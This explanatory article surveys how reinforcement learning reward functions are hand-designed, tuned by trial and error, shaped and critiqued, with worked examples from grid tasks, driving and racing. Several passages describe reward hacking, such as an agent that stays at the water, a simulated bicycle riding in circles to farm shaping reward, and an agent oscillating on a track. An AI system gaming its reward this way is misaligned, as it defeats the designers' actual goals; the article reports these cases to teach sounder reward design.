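# Hand-Programmed and Learned Reward Functions: How Reward Design Is Done and Criticised

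## What a reward function is

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer system through trial and error. The system receives a number, called a reward, after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play games, control robots and steer simulated cars, and in every case somebody first had to decide what to reward and by how much.

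The choice of reward function determines the problem the system will solve, but the teaching literature covers it only briefly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found that the field's standard textbook has four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no performance measure exists beforehand. Human engineers do this work, and Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, describe it as difficult and error-prone.

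### The Hungry Thirsty task

A toy task called Hungry Thirsty illustrates most of the ideas involved. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) devised it in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) adapted it in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* to study how experts write rewards. The adapted version works as follows.

The system moves around a grid of four by four or six by six squares. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves between squares. A run lasts 200 steps. At each step the system can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the system is not thirsty, and it removes hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water. After a drink, the system has a 0.1 chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

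A system that behaves well therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty again, and walks back to the water. How well this can work depends on the layout. On the smaller grid, the food and water are between three and nine steps apart. A system that has just drunk has about a 73% chance of getting through three steps without becoming thirsty (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but only about a 39% chance of getting through nine.

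A reward function for this task can consist of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues write them in a fixed order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. The reward function [0, 0, 1, 1] gives the agent 1 for every step when it is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

### From rewards to returns

A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here the situation comprises the system's position on the grid and whether it is hungry or thirsty, and a policy might include the rule "if thirsty and standing at the water, drink". A trajectory is the record of one run: the situations the system met and the actions it took. (Textbooks package the situations, the actions, the chances of moving from one situation to the next and the reward as a "Markov decision process".)

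Training does not aim at a high reward on any particular step. It aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole trajectory, often with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

G is the return, and r₁, r₂, ... are the rewards for each step in order. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and each reward is multiplied by it one more time than the reward before. Suppose the system is hungry for the first two of five steps and not hungry for the last three. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] gives 1 for each step without hunger, so the return is 3 with no discounting (γ = 1), about 2.91 with γ = 0.99, and about 0.44 with γ = 0.5.

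With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a meal nine steps away keeps about 91% of its value. With γ = 0.5 it keeps about 0.2%, so food at the end of a long walk adds almost nothing to the return. The discount factor is formally part of the task description, but Booth and colleagues note that people usually choose it to make learning workable. Knox and colleagues found the same habit in research on self-driving cars, where nearly all the papers they examined discounted later rewards, although an undiscounted sum is generally the correct way to state a task that has an end.

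The same policy can produce different trajectories on different runs, so training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over possible trajectories, weighted by their probability. Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example with three possible trajectories: a safe drive has a return of 10, a car that stays parked has 0, and a crash has −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Driving ranks higher as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash, a limit that the three returns imply without anyone having to specify it.

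### The task metric and the training reward

The designer uses the task metric to judge whether the system did the job. In Hungry Thirsty, this metric is the number of steps without hunger. The designer can set the training reward to something different. A training reward that stands in for what the designer wants, and may differ from it, is a proxy reward.

Even a reward function with only four numbers can differ sharply from the task metric. Suppose the designer thinks any relief is good and gives a reward of 1 for every situation except being hungry and thirsty at once: [0, 1, 1, 1]. A system that stays at the water and drinks all day collects nearly the largest possible return but scores zero on the task metric. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that earns high reward while failing the designer's purpose. Booth and colleagues screened out in advance every reward function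 that gave at least as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for either of the situations without hunger, since the best policy under such a function is to go to the water and stay there.

Everyone can agree on the metric for Hungry Thirsty, but for many real tasks, writing down a metric is itself a problem. Knox and colleagues list what driving involves, including progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passengers' comfort and the effects on everybody outside the car. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how many miles they cover per disengagement, which is when the automatic mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. That figure covers only distance and one kind of bad event.

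### Sparse and dense rewards

If the metric is what matters, it is the obvious choice of reward. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] follows this approach, because its return without discounting equals the number of steps without hunger. This reward is sparse, meaning that it comes only when the system achieves the task, whereas a dense reward gives some signal at most steps. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates both kinds with a maze. The designer can give 100 for reaching the exit and subtract 10 for hitting an obstacle, or subtract 1 for every step spent inside, so that the shortest route loses the least reward.

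Sparse rewards are hard to learn from in practice. A system that starts by acting more or less at random may take a very long time to reach its first reward, and until then it has nothing to learn from. In Hungry Thirsty, it has to drink, cross the grid and then eat before thirst returns, all by accident. Designers respond by adding reward for behaviour they think will help, which is called reward shaping. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines reward design itself as a teacher or expert replacing an uninformative reward with a crafted one.

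Singh and colleagues tested whether the substitution helps. Their version of the task had no 200-step runs; each system lived a single life of 75,000 steps on the larger grid. They tried 3,240 sets of four numbers and counted how many steps without hunger each one led to. Rewards that paid for being free of hunger and gave zero for everything else did very poorly. The best set gave a small extra penalty for being thirsty while hungry:

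| Situation | Sparse reward | Best reward that Singh and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

Water has no value in the metric, but some reward functions that penalised thirst did better than the best one that ignored it, and no other kind did. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, the difference between the first two rows. With much larger penalties, the system got plenty of water but too little food.

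Whether a reward is too sparse depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. Singh and colleagues used one simple algorithm, and they suspected that the sparse reward failed because of how that algorithm explores when no reward can be negative. Booth and colleagues offered their participants several algorithms on the 200-step version, and all of the algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, [0, 0, 1, 1].

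### The usual form of a practical reward

Outside toy problems, there are far too many situations for designers to assign a number to each. Instead, they usually pick several quantities they can measure, multiply each by a number that sets how much it counts, and add the results. Each quantity is called a reward term, and its multiplier is called its weight. Knox and colleagues describe this weighted sum as common practice.

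Their example from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has five terms. At each step the reward is:

- 1 × the metres of progress along the shortest route to the goal,
- plus 0.05 × the gain in speed, in kilometres per hour,
- minus 0.00002 × the added collision damage,
- minus 2 × the added share of the car that overlaps the pavement,
- minus 2 × the added share that overlaps the other lane.

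Suppose that in one step the car advances one metre, gains 2 km/h and drifts until another tenth of it is in the other lane. The reward is 1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so the drift cancels out the reward for twenty centimetres of progress.

A weight can't be interpreted without knowing the unit of its term. Knox and colleagues report that damage in this reward ranges from 0 to 1. If so, the damage term can never subtract more than 0.00002, and almost all of the deterrent comes from a separate rule that ends the run after a collision, which cuts off any further reward for progress. A reader who looked only at the list of terms would see a penalty for collisions and might reasonably assume it was enough to deter them.

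A designer who adds terms together also assumes that enough of one good thing can make up for a lack of another. This is sometimes false. If success means arriving without a collision, no amount of progress makes up for a crash. The terms also come in different units, such as metres, km/h and fractions of a car, with no natural way to convert between them. Designers mostly set the weights by training an agent, watching how it behaves and adjusting them.

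### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, proposed by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out when this is true. They proved that, on their reading of the hypothesis, a reward that depends only on the latest experience can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions. Four are the classical conditions of utility theory: any two outcomes can be compared, preferences are not circular, mixing two options in the same proportion with a third does not change which is better, and for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. The fifth is that putting the same experience before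 two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, which serves as the discount for that experience.

Ordinary goals can break these conditions. A taxi might be meant to earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use under a limit. A plan that meets the limit then ranks above one that earns more but exceeds it. If a coin toss decides whether the taxi follows its plan or stays parked all day, average energy use halves and both plans may meet the limit, in which case the higher-earning plan ranks first. The third condition forbids this reversal, because the parked day is the same in both gambles. Bowling and colleagues make this argument abstractly for goals that constrain averages. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) extends it to living things, on the ground that many biological drives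 require meeting a minimum rather than maximising a quantity.

The theorem establishes that a suitable reward exists for a certain class of goals, but leaves open how a designer with a half-formed idea of good driving should choose the numbers. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a single reward value, such as 7, has meaning only through the ranking of behaviour that the whole reward function produces. For example, the reward functions [0, 0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 5, 5] rank all policies identically, so they express the same goal.

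### Hand-programmed and learned

A reward function is hand-programmed when people choose its terms, set the weights and write the code themselves. The driving and grid rewards given above could all be written this way, although Singh and colleagues found theirs by automated search. A reward function is learned when an algorithm works out the rule from data that people supply, such as demonstrations of the task or choices between pairs of trajectories. A reward model is a learned reward function.

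Many systems combine hand-programming and learning. As Knox and colleagues point out, in traditional reward learning a person still picks the terms, and only the weights are learned from data. For Hungry Thirsty, a designer would show people pairs of runs, ask which run is better, and fit the four numbers to their answers. Someone would already have decided that the reward depends on hunger and thirst but not on the system's position on the grid. Methods that use a neural network for the reward don't need a fixed list of terms.

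## How designers tune rewards in practice

Designers mostly find the weights of a reward function by trying out different values, which Knox and colleagues call trial-and-error reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) records the field's joke name for it, "graduate student descent", a play on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks in small steps.

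### The loop

The process usually runs like this:

1. The designer lists things that seem to matter and that the system can measure, such as progress, speed and collision damage.
2. The designer gives each one a weight.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy with that reward. This is the only step the designer doesn't do, and it can take minutes or days.
4. The designer watches the trained policy, or plots some measure of how well it did.
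5. If the behaviour is poor, the designer decides what went wrong and changes a weight, adds a term or removes one.
6. The designer trains again, and stops when the behaviour looks good enough.

The second step often involves guesswork. Booth and colleagues watched experts tune rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. One expert gave −1 to the worst situation, 1 to the best and −0.25 to being hungry but not thirsty, then decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value" to the remaining one. The fifth step can involve more reasoning. Another expert concluded that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large, because the system also received it on every walk back to the water. About half of the experts identified a specific fault like this at least once before changing the reward.

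Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners about the reward function each had designed most recently. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined it by trial and error. The survey also covered how they went about it, and respondents could choose several answers to each question:

| Stage | Answer | Respondents (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the first version | Intuition, including how the system would learn | 15 |
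| | Someone else's reward function | 15 |
| | Knowledge of how the system should behave | 13 |
| | A performance objective for the task | 10 |
| | Demonstrations | 6 |
| Judging the result | Watching the policy after training | 18 |
| | Plotting a performance metric | 15 |
| | Watching the policy during training | 12 |
| | Plotting the return | 6 |
| | Scoring example trajectories | 2 |
| Responding to poor behaviour | Changed the reward because performance had stalled | 13 |
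| | Changed the algorithm or its settings because performance had stalled | 11 |
| | Changed the reward to close a loophole | 7 |

Fewer than half of the respondents started by stating what the task was meant to achieve. Nine of the 24 never plotted a performance metric and mostly relied on watching the agent. Few plotted the return, although training maximises it. They had good reason not to, because returns from two versions of a reward are not comparable. For example, doubling every weight doubles the return for the same behaviour.

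The last three rows suggest that designers change rewards more often because learning has stalled than because the system is exploiting a flaw in the reward. When learning stalls, they are about as likely to change the algorithm as the reward, in effect treating the reward as one more setting to adjust.

### How far the surveys reach

The sample is small and consists of volunteers from the research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities. Booth and colleagues admitted only people who had designed a reward function in the past year, so the 92% describes reward designers, not everyone who works on reinforcement learning. The difference matters because most research in the field reports results on standard benchmarks that come with a reward already attached, as Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Many researchers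 therefore never have to write one. The survey also did not ask how many rounds of tuning people went through, so someone who changed one weight once counts the same as someone who spent months on it.

Knox and colleagues found the same habit in research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and corresponded with authors to fill in missing details. Eight of the teams explained how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the algorithm learned a policy that satisfied them. One of these teams wrote the CARLA reward, so its weights of 0.05, 0.00002 and 2 came from this process.

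Knox and colleagues have no account of how the reward was designed for eleven of the papers in their driving review, so Booth and colleagues overstate its findings when they cite it as showing that all of the papers used trial and error. The papers are also at least five years old and cover only driving.

More recent papers describe the practice similarly. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, call reward design largely a manual process of trial and error, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls it laborious and error-prone even for experts. But both cite Booth and colleagues for this, and neither adds a new count. There is fairly good evidence that trial and error is normal among people who write rewards, because two different methods gave nearly the same answer, but very weak evidence on how much of it they do.

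### What goes unrecorded

Knox and colleagues examined ten of the driving papers in detail. Only one fully stated the reward function, discount factor, conditions that end a run and length of a time step. They had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

All four items affect which behaviour a reward function favours, including the ones that look like technical details. Suppose a car loses 1 point per time step and gains 100 for arriving. If the simulator takes ten steps a second, a car that waits ten seconds at a junction loses 100 points, as much as it gains by arriving. At two steps a second, it loses only 20. Without knowing the length of a step, a reader can't tell from the reward function whether it strongly favours jumping the queue.

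Knox and colleagues found no formal documentation of how designers judge one reward function against another, and they report that practice varies substantially among designers. When a paper presents a reward function without explaining its design, they suspect trial and error. For example, someone who reads that CARLA subtracts 2 for overlap with the pavement cannot tell from the number whether the team also tried 1 and 5, what went wrong with those, or whether 2 was the first guess.

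### Why designers don't just train on the metric

A designer who has a task metric could train on it directly and skip the tuning. The usual objection is that such metrics are too sparse.

Large penalties can also stop an agent from learning. In the driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip was worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A half-trained car that crashes on half its trips has an expected return from driving of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20, so staying parked is better. If it learns this, it stops driving, gathers no more experience and never improves. Knox and colleagues say designers could give this as a reason for keeping collision penalties light.

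A designer who runs into the trap might cut the crash penalty to −5. The same half-trained car's expected reward from driving is now 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so it keeps practising. But the change also raises the crash rate at which staying parked becomes the better choice, from one in six trips to two in three. The designer chose −5 to get learning started, but unless somebody raises the penalty again, it also sets how much risk the finished car should accept.

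Singh, Lewis and Barto put the general problem in mathematical form. Singh and colleagues treated the choice of reward as a search for whichever one leads a given learner to do best on the metric. In notation close to that of Booth and colleagues:

r* = argmaxᵣ E[M(τ)], where τ comes from the policy π(r, D)

M is the task metric and τ is a trajectory. D is the learner, meaning the algorithm, its settings and the task it trains on. π(r, D) is the policy D learns when trained on reward r. To apply the formula, a designer trains a system on each candidate reward, scores the results on the metric and keeps the reward with the highest average score, even if that reward doesn't resemble the metric.

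If the metric can be written as a reward, as it can in Hungry Thirsty, and later steps are not discounted, a perfect learner trained on the metric finds the policy with the highest possible score, so no other reward can do better. A different reward can therefore help only because of the learner's limits, such as too little training time, poor exploration or a discount factor that gives distant rewards little weight.

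The learner that Singh and colleagues used had limits of this kind, which is why a penalty for thirst could help it. The best reward for this learner also pays 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, even though the metric counts those two situations equally. The search selected this reward because the learner did best with it. Singh and colleagues counted every step of the system's life, including the early ones when it was still learning, so a reward that taught the task sooner scored higher.

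A reward that works well with one learning set-up can fail with another. Booth and colleagues tested the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], which is close to the example above. They trained a simple learner with it for 2,000 runs of 200 steps, and repeated this training 1,000 times. The learner averaged about 99,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.99, but about 10,000 when it was 0.5.

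The likely reason is that this reward makes being hungry slightly worse after a drink (−0.1) than before it (−0.05). Drinking therefore lowers the reward on every step until the system reaches the food. For a far-sighted learner, the food's reward outweighs this loss, but a short-sighted learner discounts it too heavily. Someone who tuned these four numbers at a discount factor of 0.99 would not have seen the problem.

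Designers don't tune rewards only because agents have difficulty learning. In the experiment with experts, 97% of participants added shaping even though the task didn't need it.

### A racing agent with eight terms

GT Sophy is a reinforcement learning agent that Sony AI built for the Gran Turismo racing games, and it has beaten top human players. Its reward shows what years of this kind of work can produce. In the earliest work on learned racing, the car had the track to itself and the goal was simply a fast lap, which was easy to reward. According to Ma and colleagues, rewards became more complex once researchers put other cars on the track, because the agent then had to respect the rules of motor racing. The version of GT Sophy that they describe has eight terms:

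| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Progress | Distance gained along the centre line of the track |
| Off course | The longest time any one tyre has spent off the course since the last observation |
| Wall | Contact with a wall |
| Collision at fault | For collisions that the agent caused, the square of the difference in velocity between the cars |
| Any collision | Contact with another car, whoever caused it |
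| Passing | Places gained or lost against opponents within a certain distance |
| Steering change | How far the steering angle moved |
| Steering history | How often the steering changed direction in a short period |

Progress earns reward, passing can add or subtract reward, and the other six terms are penalties. Ma and colleagues describe the terms in words but don't give their weights, so the table shows what the designers cared about but not how much they cared about each term.

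Several terms contain design decisions that are easy to miss. Because the velocity difference is squared, the penalty for hitting another car at a difference of 10 metres per second is 25 times the penalty at 2. The designers also had to write a rule for who is at fault in a collision, which race stewards argue about, and Ma and colleagues describe the resulting term as a complex one that "tries to determine collision fault". The second collision term applies regardless of fault, so an agent loses reward even when another car rams it. This gives it a reason to avoid reckless opponents as well as reckless driving of its own.

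The two steering terms have little to do with winning. They discourage sudden or jittery movements.

Ma and colleagues credit the reward to reinforcement learning experts and game designers, who refined it over time. The game designers matter because no formula exists for good sportsmanship. Human experts usually judge it by watching the agents that Sony intends to release, so the designers were tuning numbers towards a standard they could recognise but not write down. For their own experiments, Ma and colleagues needed a measurable substitute, and they used the time spent in contact with other cars and the time spent off the course.

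In car racing, a reward function's weights matter as much as its terms. Ma and colleagues took two poorly performing reward functions written by a language model and changed only their weights, until their rewards on a sample of recorded driving almost perfectly matched those of a much better function. They then trained new agents with the reweighted functions. Both finished races in better positions, but one also spent more time colliding with other cars. New weights can therefore improve a poor reward without changing its terms, but close agreement on recorded driving doesn't guarantee the same behaviour after training.

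### What a round of tuning costs

Training time limits how many reward functions a designer can try. In Hungry Thirsty, training a neural-network system takes 3 to 11 minutes, and each expert in the study by Booth and colleagues tried about four reward functions in under an hour. Training GT Sophy from scratch takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so trying four reward functions one after another on that equipment would take about 40 days.

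Designers can try every combination of reward values only in toy problems. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each of the four numbers in Hungry Thirsty, which gives 6,561 combinations, and tested the 5,196 that passed their screening. Eight weights with nine possible values each give about 43 million combinations. If training with each one took ten days, one set of machines would take more than a million years to get through them. Designers therefore have to judge which few versions are worth training.

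No source here gives the number of versions of the reward that a large project goes through. Ma and colleagues speak of "countless hours" of expert work on GT Sophy's reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that in automated loops, where a language model rewrites the reward, additional rounds bring diminishing returns, probably because later rounds mainly adjust weights and rarely change the reward's structure. Returns may well diminish for human designers too, but nobody has measured this.

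Designers can save time by training each candidate reward function for a shorter period. In their automated search, Ma and colleagues gave each candidate 300 units of training instead of the 1,500 that GT Sophy gets, which cut the time from about ten days to two. They note that the agents had probably not settled into their final behaviour by the end of these shorter runs. Knox and colleagues suspect that people who tune rewards by hand also compare candidates on short runs, then train the winner for much longer. If so, they are choosing rewards by watching partly trained systems, and would not see any loophole that takes longer to find.

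## The case for better hand design

Defenders of hand-written rewards mostly accept these criticisms but blame current practice rather than hand design itself. They argue that the field has hardly tried to design rewards well by hand. Knox, lead author on the driving review, says in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that reward design has no best practices yet.

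The main attraction of a hand-written reward is that people can read it. Anyone who reads the CARLA reward closely can see that its damage term is too small to deter a crash, point to the weight responsible and propose another. A stakeholder, meaning anyone the system's behaviour affects, can object that the reward has no term for passengers' comfort. Keeping the reward under version control also gives the team a dated record of every change.

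People can also test a hand-written reward without training anything. In an example from Knox's lecture, a car gains 1 point for each stretch of road it covers and loses 1 for a crash. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes scores 4 − 1 = 3, while a car that stays parked scores 0, so the reward ranks the crash above staying parked. The fault is in one line, the crash penalty. The same arithmetic shows that a penalty of 5 would still be too small, because a car that crashed after six stretches would come out ahead. (This comparison is one of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues applied to published driving rewards.)

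A designer could find the same wrong ranking by running a neural-network reward model on the same two drives, but would have no single line to correct. Knox also argues that a well-specified reward can lead to performance far beyond what people can demonstrate or recognise when they compare examples. He concedes that such a reward is harder to use than demonstrations or comparisons.

### Reward outcomes, not methods

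The basic rule is to reward the outcome the designer wants, not the behaviour the designer expects to produce it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give this advice in their widely used AI textbook, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give it in almost the same words in their reinforcement learning textbook. Knox's version is "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

He illustrates it with a grid where the agent should reach a goal as quickly as possible. There is no discounting, and the run ends at the goal.

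| Reward | What the return counts | What the best policy does |
|---|---|---|
| −1 for every step | Steps taken | Takes the shortest route |
| 1 for a step towards the goal, 0 otherwise | Steps towards the goal | Steps back and forth and never finishes |
| 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 otherwise | Steps in any other direction | Takes the route the designer thought was shortest |

The reward in the last row works only while the designer is right about the route. If somebody moves the goal, or the designer has misjudged how to get round a wall, the agent learns the wrong route. With a reward of −1 for every step, the agent can find a route that the designer missed.

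Designers often know something useful about good behaviour. Sutton and Barto recommend putting that knowledge into the agent's starting policy or its starting estimates of how much reward each situation leads to. The agent can then correct a bad hint through experience, whereas a term in the reward stays however much the agent learns.

A reward for outcomes need not be sparse. A penalty for every step measures an outcome, the time taken, and still gives the agent a signal at every step. Sowerby (2022, *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*) found that step penalties taught agents faster than a reward for reaching the goal, in tests on small tasks with Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. This result fits what Singh and colleagues suspected, that their sparse reward failed because it was never negative. Some outcomes are harder to measure at every step. A reward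 of 1 for winning a game of Go has an expected return equal to the probability of winning, which is easy to interpret, but the agent gets no signal until the game ends.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning, draws nearly the opposite lesson from reward hacking. It argues that designers need to be specific about how the system should achieve the outcome. This disagreement is partly about words. If passengers dislike being thrown about, smooth driving is an outcome in its own right and belongs in the reward. But a penalty on sharp steering is a hint about method if the designer adds it only because they believe sharp steering slows the car down.

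Terms in real reward functions can be hard to classify as shaping or part of the task. Knox counts CARLA's penalty for overlapping the opposite lane as shaping, presumably because the goal is to avoid collisions, but a traffic lawyer might reasonably call staying in lane part of the task. So the rule doesn't settle what belongs in a reward, but designers who follow it have to say why each term is there.

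### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Some tasks are too hard to learn without extra rewards as hints, but if those rewards are badly designed, the agent can learn to collect them instead of doing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because on each lap it earned reward while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away.

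Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a track that has four positions and a goal at the end. Each move along the track gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. From the first position, the direct route gives a total of 100 − 3 = 97. If the designer adds 3 for every move forward along the track, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives 1. With no discounting, an agent that repeats this forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

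The designer can fix this by taking the 3 points away when the agent moves back. A forward move then earns 2 points and a backward move loses 4 points, so going forward and back loses 2, as it did before the designer added any hint.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the situation is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

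F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's discount factor. Over a run of three steps, starting in s₀, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks to nothing, and

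return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀)

Every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount, so the policies keep their order and the best one stays the best. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. But the agent now gets some credit as soon as it reaches a promising situation, instead of waiting for the final reward.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

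- The potential depends only on the situation, and the shaping uses the same discount factor as the task.
- The policies under comparison start from the same situations with the same probabilities. Muslimani and colleagues proved that otherwise some choice of potential can reverse their order.
- If there is no discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end state, and the potential there should be zero.

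Stopping a run at a fixed time can break the guarantee. Suppose a designer gives the water in Hungry Thirsty a potential of 5 and every other square 0, with no discounting. A run that ends at the water after its 200 steps keeps 5 extra points, as much as it would earn for five steps without hunger. Knox adds that people often overlook another assumption of the theorem, that the learner keeps a separate value for each situation, which a neural network does not do.

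Ng and colleagues also proved that any change that doesn't take this form can make the agent learn a worse policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. The one exception is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later gave the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Ng and colleagues attribute some well-known shaping failures to rewards that were not differences in potential. The bicycle reward has this fault. Without discounting, differences in potential must add up to zero over any closed loop, and the bicycle reward does not.

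The theorem holds for any potential, but a useful one approximates how much reward the agent can still expect. In one test task, the agent moved around a grid and received a reward of −1 for each step. Each attempted move worked 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward the agent would receive on the way there. The potential is −10 eight squares from the goal and −8.75 seven squares away, so a step closer earns a bonus of 1.25 and a step back loses the same amount. Perfect estimates would leave the agent with almost nothing to learn, but a designer who could supply them would have little need to train it.

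Potential-based shaping preserves the underlying reward's ranking of policies, including any mistakes in it. Knox therefore recommends writing an unshaped reward that states the task correctly, then adding any shaping as a separate function. The designer can plot both returns during training, and if the shaped return rises while the unshaped one falls, the shaping is leading the agent away from the task. The designer can also gradually remove the shaping during training.

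Knox would likewise separate the discount factor into one value for stating the task and another for helping the algorithm learn. Self-driving research often uses ten time steps a second. With γ = 0.99, a reward keeps 10% of its value after about 23 seconds and 1% after about 46, so events a minute away count for almost nothing. This may suit a learning algorithm, but few people would choose it to describe good driving.

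### From objectives to weights

A designer still needs a way to choose which terms to include and how much weight to give each. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (August 2026), Shi and Knox propose a procedure that starts from a description of the task in ordinary language.

The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both save time, while "avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" save money. "Drive safely" reduces collisions, and "drive smoothly" reduces passengers' discomfort. The designer then chooses a measure for each outcome: trip time in seconds, trip cost in dollars, peak acceleration for collisions and a satisfaction score for comfort.

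This step requires judgement, which can be wrong. Peak acceleration is a questionable measure of collisions, since it is high when a car brakes hard to avoid a child and may be very low when a car bumps a cyclist at walking pace. For measures that an agent could exploit, Shi and Knox suggest using several at once, so that the agent can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants.

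This usually produces more measures than the reward needs. The designer draws a diagram of which measures cause which and gives each one a cost. The reward covers a measure if it includes that measure or covers all of its direct causes. If harsh braking and sharp steering were the only causes of discomfort and cost 1 each to measure, while surveying passengers about discomfort cost 10, the reward could leave out the survey. Shi and Knox show that a standard algorithm quickly finds the lowest-cost set that covers every measure.

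Despite the saving, this substitution moves back towards rewarding methods, because the agent now loses points for sharp steering whether or not anybody minded. It also depends on the accuracy of the diagram. If a bad road surface also causes discomfort but the diagram omits it, the reward leaves out part of the objective.

Someone sets the weights by choosing between invented trips. One question might be whether they would pay $5 to arrive ten minutes sooner. If they would, a minute is worth at least 50 cents to them, and the next question can test a higher price. With more terms the geometry is harder, but each answer still rules out a large part of the remaining combinations of weights. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms, and only slowly with the precision required.

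The algorithm generates each question to divide the weight combinations that remain possible, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means that a careless answer can rule out the right weights and no later contradiction will reveal the mistake.

Shi and Knox report no user study and trained no agents, so the evidence for the procedure consists of proofs about the algorithms. The weights are learned, but a person still chooses the terms for stated reasons, and the result is a short list that other people can read.

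### Measuring agreement before training

Someone who can read a reward function may still be unable to predict what an agent will do with it. *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives*, by Knox and James MacGlashan (2024), describes ways to find mismatches between a reward and the preferences of the people it should serve. According to Muslimani and colleagues, those methods only show whether a mismatch exists. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, gives the degree of agreement as a number between −1 and 1.

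A stakeholder looks at pairs of trajectories and says which is better in each. The designer then calculates the return of every trajectory under the proposed reward and counts how often the two rankings agree:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings. P is the number of pairs that the reward and the stakeholder rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the stakeholder. Without ties, the formula is (P − Q)/(P + Q). A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means the reward reverses every preference.

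Under the reward that gives 1 for each stretch of road and subtracts 1 for a crash, a safe trip of eight stretches scores 8, a crash halfway through scores 3 and a parked car scores 0. The crash therefore scores higher than the parked car, which the stakeholder prefers.

| Pair | Stakeholder's choice | Higher return | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival or parked | Arrival | Arrival (8 to 0) | Yes |
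| Arrival or crash | Arrival | Arrival (8 to 3) | Yes |
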